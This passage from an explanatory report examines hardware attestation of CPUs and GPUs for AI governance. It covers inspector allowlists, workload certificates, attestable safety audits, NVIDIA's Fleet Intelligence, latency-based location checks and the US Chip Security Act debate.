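A stricter approach is to accept reports only from particular CPUs that somebody has checked in person. Chuang and colleagues say that several blockchain projects were introducing lists of such CPUs, or checks on location, after learning of the attack. According to the Ritual engineer's post, every network that published a response either already restricted who could join or began to do so, so a valid report alone was no longer enough.

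The Proof of Cloud Alliance maintains a shared database of verified cloud hardware. Its specification has three levels. At the lowest, human witnesses confirm that a given provider controls a given machine. The next level uses DCEA, and the highest requires continuous monitoring. Only the witness level was operating when the Ritual engineer wrote the post, and the engineer judged that checking each CPU by hand does not scale.

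That judgement is fair for a volunteer alliance covering hosting companies around the world, but may be too pessimistic for an inspectorate. If recording each server takes five minutes, one person would need about 107 hours to record the 1,280 servers of a 10,240-GPU cluster, and a small team could finish in a few days.

A list is vulnerable at enrolment. If the owner extracted a CPU's key before the inspector arrived, forged reports would appear to come from an approved machine. A factory reset in the inspector's presence would give the server a new identity, so forgeries under the old one would fail, but the owner could still extract the new key later.

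### Connecting the GPU

All these checks concern the CPU. They help with the GPU only indirectly, by giving a customer more reason to trust the software that fetches the GPU's report.

An inspector could also add GPUs to the list, as in the whole-server check that Sun and colleagues propose. This would stop the owner from using a report from an unlisted GPU, but the owner could still relay messages to a listed GPU that had been moved elsewhere.

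A more direct fix would be to include the confidential VM's identity in the report from the GPU serving it. NVIDIA's documentation does not list a VM's identity among the contents of its reports. Putting a hash of the VM's key in the nonce would not be enough, because a GPU elsewhere would sign any nonce it received. Microsoft's Vera Rubin demonstration in November 2026 bound two CPU tokens to each other, but its published list of checks does not include binding those tokens to the GPUs' reports.

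The TDISP standard could make the link less dependent on the driver. But a remote inspector would still learn the result from the CPU's attestation, so an owner who had extracted the CPU's key could forge that evidence too.

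## Governance proposals and trials that build on GPU attestation

Before NVIDIA sold a GPU with a confidential mode, governance researchers were asking for hardware that could support a developer's claims. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) argued that AI needed new ways to verify claims about the hardware used to build it. It also argued that the distribution of computing power affects who can verify claims, although verifying them may take less computing power than developing AI.

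Researchers have since worked mainly on verifying what a developer's chips computed, while US politicians have focused on where exported chips end up. NVIDIA has begun to use GPU attestation for export control under pressure from those politicians.

### What researchers want chips to report

O'Gara and colleagues based their paper on an interdisciplinary workshop. They want hardware to report how much computation a training run used, how the owner configured the cluster and where the chips were. They also consider having the hardware enforce rules.

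NVIDIA's attestation report contains none of this information.

GPUs already have performance counters that could help count computation, but confidential mode normally turns them off, which hides some of the data an inspector would want. The GPU could instead keep the count privately and sign only the total, but NVIDIA would have to write and sign the firmware for that.

Even a rough total would be useful. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so a cluster of 10,000 would need at least a million seconds, or about 12 days, to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. A trustworthy record that the cluster had been busy for only a week would show that it had not crossed the threshold at that precision, though the owner could still have used other chips.

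O'Gara and colleagues present these mechanisms as open research questions. They do not claim that today's GPUs already provide them.

### Certificates for a workload

Baker and colleagues describe the mechanism in more detail, with hardware backing a "workload certificate", a signed description of the job that a cluster ran. They assume that the AI chips and CPUs have secure boot and that any tampering with it would leave evidence. Confidential computing is optional in their design.

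The scheme depends on system software that the inspector has approved, and works roughly like this:

1. The owner loads a job with a declaration in a fixed format. The declaration states whether the job is training or inference, and which memory locations or data packets will hold the model's weights, the training data and the usage data.
2. The system software uses the declaration to find those items. It checks that the model, data and code have the required properties, for example by verifying the results of a safety evaluation.
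3. The hardware signs a certificate linking the result to the approved software.

The system software needs the declaration because a GPU's memory holds only numbers, and nothing marks one block as weights and another as text. A dishonest owner could mislabel the blocks. The software might catch crude lies, since training repeatedly changes the weights but only reads the data. More careful disguises would be harder to detect. Clusters can also run jobs unrelated to AI, such as weather simulations, and Baker and colleagues list separate options for handling those.

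The H100 already has secure boot, which accepts firmware signed by NVIDIA, but an inspector would want to approve the software that reads declarations and issues certificates. On current machines, much of that software would run on the CPU, so the CPU's attestation report would have to identify it.

The CPU also matters because it sends the GPU its work. Baker and colleagues warn that a malicious CPU could send unlogged instructions to a compliant AI chip, and that a malicious AI chip could exchange data without logging it. A manufacturer could build in such behaviour, and an owner might achieve something similar by extracting a CPU's signing key and forging evidence about the software.

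Existing machines therefore meet the proposal's requirement for secure boot but not its requirement that tampering leave evidence. *Proof of Cloud* suggests tamper-evident enclosures, which might meet the second requirement without a new GPU design.

### Safety tests inside a TEE

A developer may not want to give an auditor its model's weights, and the auditor may refuse to share its test questions because the developer could train the model to answer them. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety benchmarks inside a TEE, so that auditors and users can verify a model's compliance without exposing the model or sensitive data.

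On the confidential machines that clouds rent out today, an audit of this kind could run as follows:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on a test program and record its hash.
2. A cloud provider starts a confidential VM with a GPU. Both parties check the CPU's and the GPU's attestation reports and confirm that the VM contains the agreed program.
3. The developer sends the encrypted weights and the auditor sends the encrypted questions. Each releases its decryption key only to that VM.
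4. The program hashes the weights and the questions, runs the test and calculates a score.
5. The program puts a hash of these results in the custom data field of a new CPU report, which the CPU signs.

The GPU's report shows only that the model ran on a genuine GPU in confidential mode, while the CPU's report identifies the test program and connects it to the score. If a new CPU report covered the score but not the hash of the weights, the developer could attach a good result to a different model.

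The same hash could later let users check that they are talking to the audited model. A company could run its deployed model in a TEE that reports the hash of the loaded weights, and users could compare that hash with the one in the audit. Without this second check, the audit would show only that a safe model exists.

*Attestable Audits* acknowledges that the approach still depends on the hardware makers. It also matters who owns the machine. If the developer hosted the test, it would have physical access to the CPU whose signature the auditor relied on, but the developer's weights would be at risk if the auditor hosted it. A large cloud provider that neither party controls would be the safest host.

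This use of attestation resembles the commercial one, because the developer wants the certificate and loses it by refusing to cooperate. It needs no new hardware for models that fit on existing confidential machines. Eight H100s with 80 GB each could hold at most 320 billion parameters at 16-bit precision, and that would leave no memory to run the test. A larger model would need compression or newer hardware.

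### Smuggling and the Chip Security Act

The demand for location checks comes from US limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. The Decoder reports US smuggling charges over NVIDIA chips worth more than $160 million. Reuters reports that prosecutors in Singapore charged three people with fraud in a case about servers that may have contained NVIDIA chips. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers are taking computers with NVIDIA chips into China.

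Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who trained as a physicist, began promoting a bill in 2025 to track the location of AI chips. Reuters reported that his proposal would give the Commerce Department six months to write rules requiring the tracking technology. Reuters also cited two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations, who said the company already tracks its own AI chips across its data centres. That is easier than tracking exported chips, since Google owns both the chips and the buildings.

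Foster later co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three ways of verifying location under the draft:

- **Inspection of facilities.** Someone visits the site and checks that the chips are there. GPU attestation is not necessary for this, but signed device identifiers could help the visitor match chips to sales records.
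- **Attestation by companies.** A company states where its chips are. Despite the name, this does not require a chip to sign anything.
- **Location pings.** The GPU answers a signal in a way that helps establish where it is. This is the strictest option, and the one with the most use for GPU attestation.

Congress could therefore pass the bill without requiring cryptographic evidence from any GPU. The Commerce Department would determine how much the law relied on attestation by choosing which methods to accept.

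By 4 December 2026, the bill was close to passing. Its supporters wanted to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had backed the chip measures for the first time. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

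According to Faisal, the Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. It would join the defence package along with two other bills. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict the export and servicing of chipmaking machines.

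The AI Overwatch Act also covers Chinese companies' remote access to GPUs in other countries, which location tracking cannot prevent. The Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Enforcing such a rule requires knowing who the users are, which neither a GPU's attestation report nor its location reveals.

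### NVIDIA's tracking software

NVIDIA confirmed in December 2025 that it had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in. It had demonstrated the software privately but not released it. According to the Reuters report published by Free Malaysia Today as *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), the software would be optional and would use the GPUs' confidential computing capabilities.

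The program became Fleet Intelligence, a service for monitoring large numbers of GPUs. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) dates its general release to May 2026. NVIDIA offers it free to owners, operators and cloud tenants, and has confirmed that it uses attestation technology from confidential computing:

1. The operator installs an agent, a small background program, on each server.
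2. The agent sends NVIDIA's cloud service a stream of data on the GPUs' use, power, temperature, errors and connections.
3. The agent also obtains signed measurements from each GPU, and NRAS checks them.
4. The operator sees the results for the whole fleet and can download them as a report. The checks run daily or on demand.

Fleet Intelligence runs the same check as a tenant to maintain an inventory, and NVIDIA does not mention the agent running inside a confidential VM. An inspector can therefore use a GPU's signature without the isolation that confidential computing also provides.

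Fleet Intelligence attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. It monitors Hopper GPUs but does not attest them, and NVIDIA does not explain why. An auditor using the service would have to rely on what the agent reports about a Hopper GPU.

The agent runs on the operator's server. NVIDIA has published the agent's source code so that customers can see what it collects, and says the agent cannot change the server's configuration. An operator could still run an altered copy, however. It could not forge a Blackwell GPU's signature, but it might report false figures for power or use, because NVIDIA describes only the integrity measurements as signed.

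#### From option to requirement

NVIDIA at first presented location checks as optional. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* reports that customers would opt in, and that NVIDIA described the software as a tool for managing fleets of chips, not a "kill switch" for disabling them remotely. Later, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official NVIDIA partners.

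On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The requirement is meant to let them verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. NVIDIA said the service already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and that its staff would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

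The figure of 100,000 is evidence that NVIDIA can run the service at scale. It does not show how many of those GPUs NVIDIA attests, since the service also covers Hopper. NVIDIA does not say what share of its exported GPUs the total represents, or whether anyone has tried to deceive the system.

Daily checks could quickly reveal that a GPU had stopped reporting, perhaps because it was stolen, though a broken network connection would look the same. They would miss a GPU that a smuggler diverted before its buyer installed the agent. To detect that diversion, NVIDIA or BIS would have to compare the fleet reports with sales records and ask why the GPU had never appeared.

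### Estimating location from delay

Because an attestation report does not contain the GPU's location, an operator could move a GPU from a data centre in Malaysia to China, route its internet traffic through the Malaysian data centre, and still pass NVIDIA's integrity check every day.

According to the Reuters account, NVIDIA's software would estimate location from the time messages take to travel between the GPU's server and servers run by NVIDIA. An NVIDIA official said the result would be about as precise as other internet-based location services. In its description of the released product, NVIDIA does not explain how the product determines location, so the method may have changed since the demonstration.

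Delay can set a limit on distance because a signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond and has to travel both ways:

maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a server in Singapore sends a GPU a nonce and receives a signed answer 8 milliseconds later, the GPU can be at most 800 km away. An answer from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. The operator can make a GPU appear farther away by delaying its answer, but not closer, because the operator cannot make the signal travel faster.

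The limit is useful only if the GPU signs quickly. If signing took 20 milliseconds, the answer in the example would arrive after 28 milliseconds, and the limit would grow to 2,800 km, too far to rule out Shenzhen. An inspector could subtract the signing time only if it was predictable. AMD's CPUs take about 4.4 milliseconds to produce an attestation report, which would add 440 km of uncertainty. A location check might therefore need a faster kind of signed answer than a full attestation report.

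Internet traffic also rarely takes the shortest route, and busy networks add delay. Placing several timing servers near approved data centres would help, and so would repeating the test and using the fastest answer. Neither would help if the operator had extracted the GPU's signing key, because a small computer beside a timing server could then answer in the GPU's place.

For export control, an estimate of which country a GPU is in may be enough to prompt a visit. An inspector who needed to know that the GPU was still in a particular building would need other evidence.

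### The dispute over building on attestation

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a US advocacy group, makes the most direct case for using features already in the chips. It argues that modern GPUs can prove their configuration remotely, that NVIDIA sells this capability to cloud customers, and that location pings would extend the same infrastructure. It also cites prototypes on the H100.

NVIDIA's engineers may agree that the proposed measures are feasible. According to Newsroom America, Foster told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had said of them in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account.

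The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which NVIDIA belongs, took the opposite public position in March 2026, when it opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The general release of Fleet Intelligence two months later weakened the claim that tracking may be infeasible. "Untested" is still partly justified, because success with cooperative customers does not show that the service can catch a smuggler.

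The two sides are partly arguing about different tasks. Attestation already gives each GPU a hard-to-forge identity, which a location system would otherwise have to create. However, the Action Fund's argument leaves open how well the system would work against a smuggler, who, unlike a cloud tenant, benefits when the check misses something.

How much this mismatch matters depends on what the attestation is for. Someone smuggling GPUs for profit might find it cheaper to avoid enrolment than to extract a key from a chip, so imperfect attestation combined with good sales records could still catch many cases. A government hiding a large training run could fund a more technical attack, so evidence good enough to deter smugglers might not satisfy a treaty inspector.

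#### Privacy and security

The Action Fund rejects a comparison with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government encryption device that would have let officials read private communications. It points out that the Clipper Chip was a classified programme with secret algorithms. It says that under the Chip Security Act, companies would run the verification themselves and notify the government only after confirming a diversion, and unclassified reports to Congress would cover their work.

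That answers the charge of secret government surveillance better than it answers concerns about NVIDIA. A neocloud that installs Fleet Intelligence sends NVIDIA, its supplier, detailed data on how heavily it uses its GPUs and how often they fail. NVIDIA could use this data to infer whether the company is growing or struggling before setting the price of its next order. A location check needs far less data, so a regulator could limit what the agent sends for compliance purposes.

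Opponents also say that location checks would create new vulnerabilities. The Action Fund replies that the checks use infrastructure already built into the chips. That reply is reasonable for the GPU's signing function, which exists whether or not anyone tracks the GPU. It is less convincing for the agent that runs on every enrolled server, or for a central record of where large numbers of valuable GPUs are. An intruder could use that record to choose targets.

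#### Vendor power and foreign distrust

China's government objects to tracking by an American supplier. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that China's cyber regulator had met with NVIDIA over "serious security issues" with its chips. The regulator cited claims that the chips had location tracking and could be shut down remotely. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling* reports that NVIDIA has strongly denied that its chips have backdoors.

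Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025) reports that Chinese regulators later also asked about the new location software, concerned that it could be used for monitoring. Outsiders can address part of that concern by examining the published agent, but they cannot confirm that the GPU's firmware lacks a hidden function, because the firmware remains closed.

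Tracking a GPU does not disable it. Even if NVIDIA revoked its certificate, the GPU could still compute for an owner who ignored the failed check. But O'Gara and colleagues include policy enforcement among the possible uses of hardware mechanisms, so a foreign buyer has some reason to wonder whether a reporting requirement will eventually be used to control the GPUs.

The history of Fleet Intelligence adds to that doubt. In less than a year, NVIDIA went from offering it to customers as an optional tool to requiring a class of foreign companies to use it, with a US agency as the auditor. Supporters can point out that NVIDIA announced the change openly and that smuggling was a reason to make it. A government considering attestation under a treaty would still have to ask who could change the terms later.

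Evidence from Fleet Intelligence would depend on NVIDIA at every step. This matters for proposals like that of Baker and colleagues, in which rival states would both have to accept the evidence. BIS can audit the result, but it represents only one of those states.

#### NVIDIA's position on compulsory controls

NVIDIA's public position has moved towards compulsory controls as pressure from Congress has grown. In 2025 it lobbied to remove an earlier export measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defence bill. At the December 2026 hearing, Senator Jim Banks said NVIDIA had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill and now claimed to support it. Huang said he did not recall the comment Banks raised.

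Bloomberg described the November announcement as a shift from NVIDIA's past opposition to tighter controls (cited in Stanciuc 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*). NVIDIA now says it trusts Congress, working with the administration, to decide which chips may go to countries of concern and how many. It also supports giving the Commerce Department's remote-access rules a basis in law.

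NVIDIA's announcement says the company looks forward to working with Congress and the administration against smuggling, but that part of the announcement does not endorse the Chip Security Act or location pings by name. NVIDIA has accepted compulsory tracking for foreign neoclouds under a programme it runs itself. It is unclear whether it would accept a method designed by the Commerce Department or a verifier operated by someone else.
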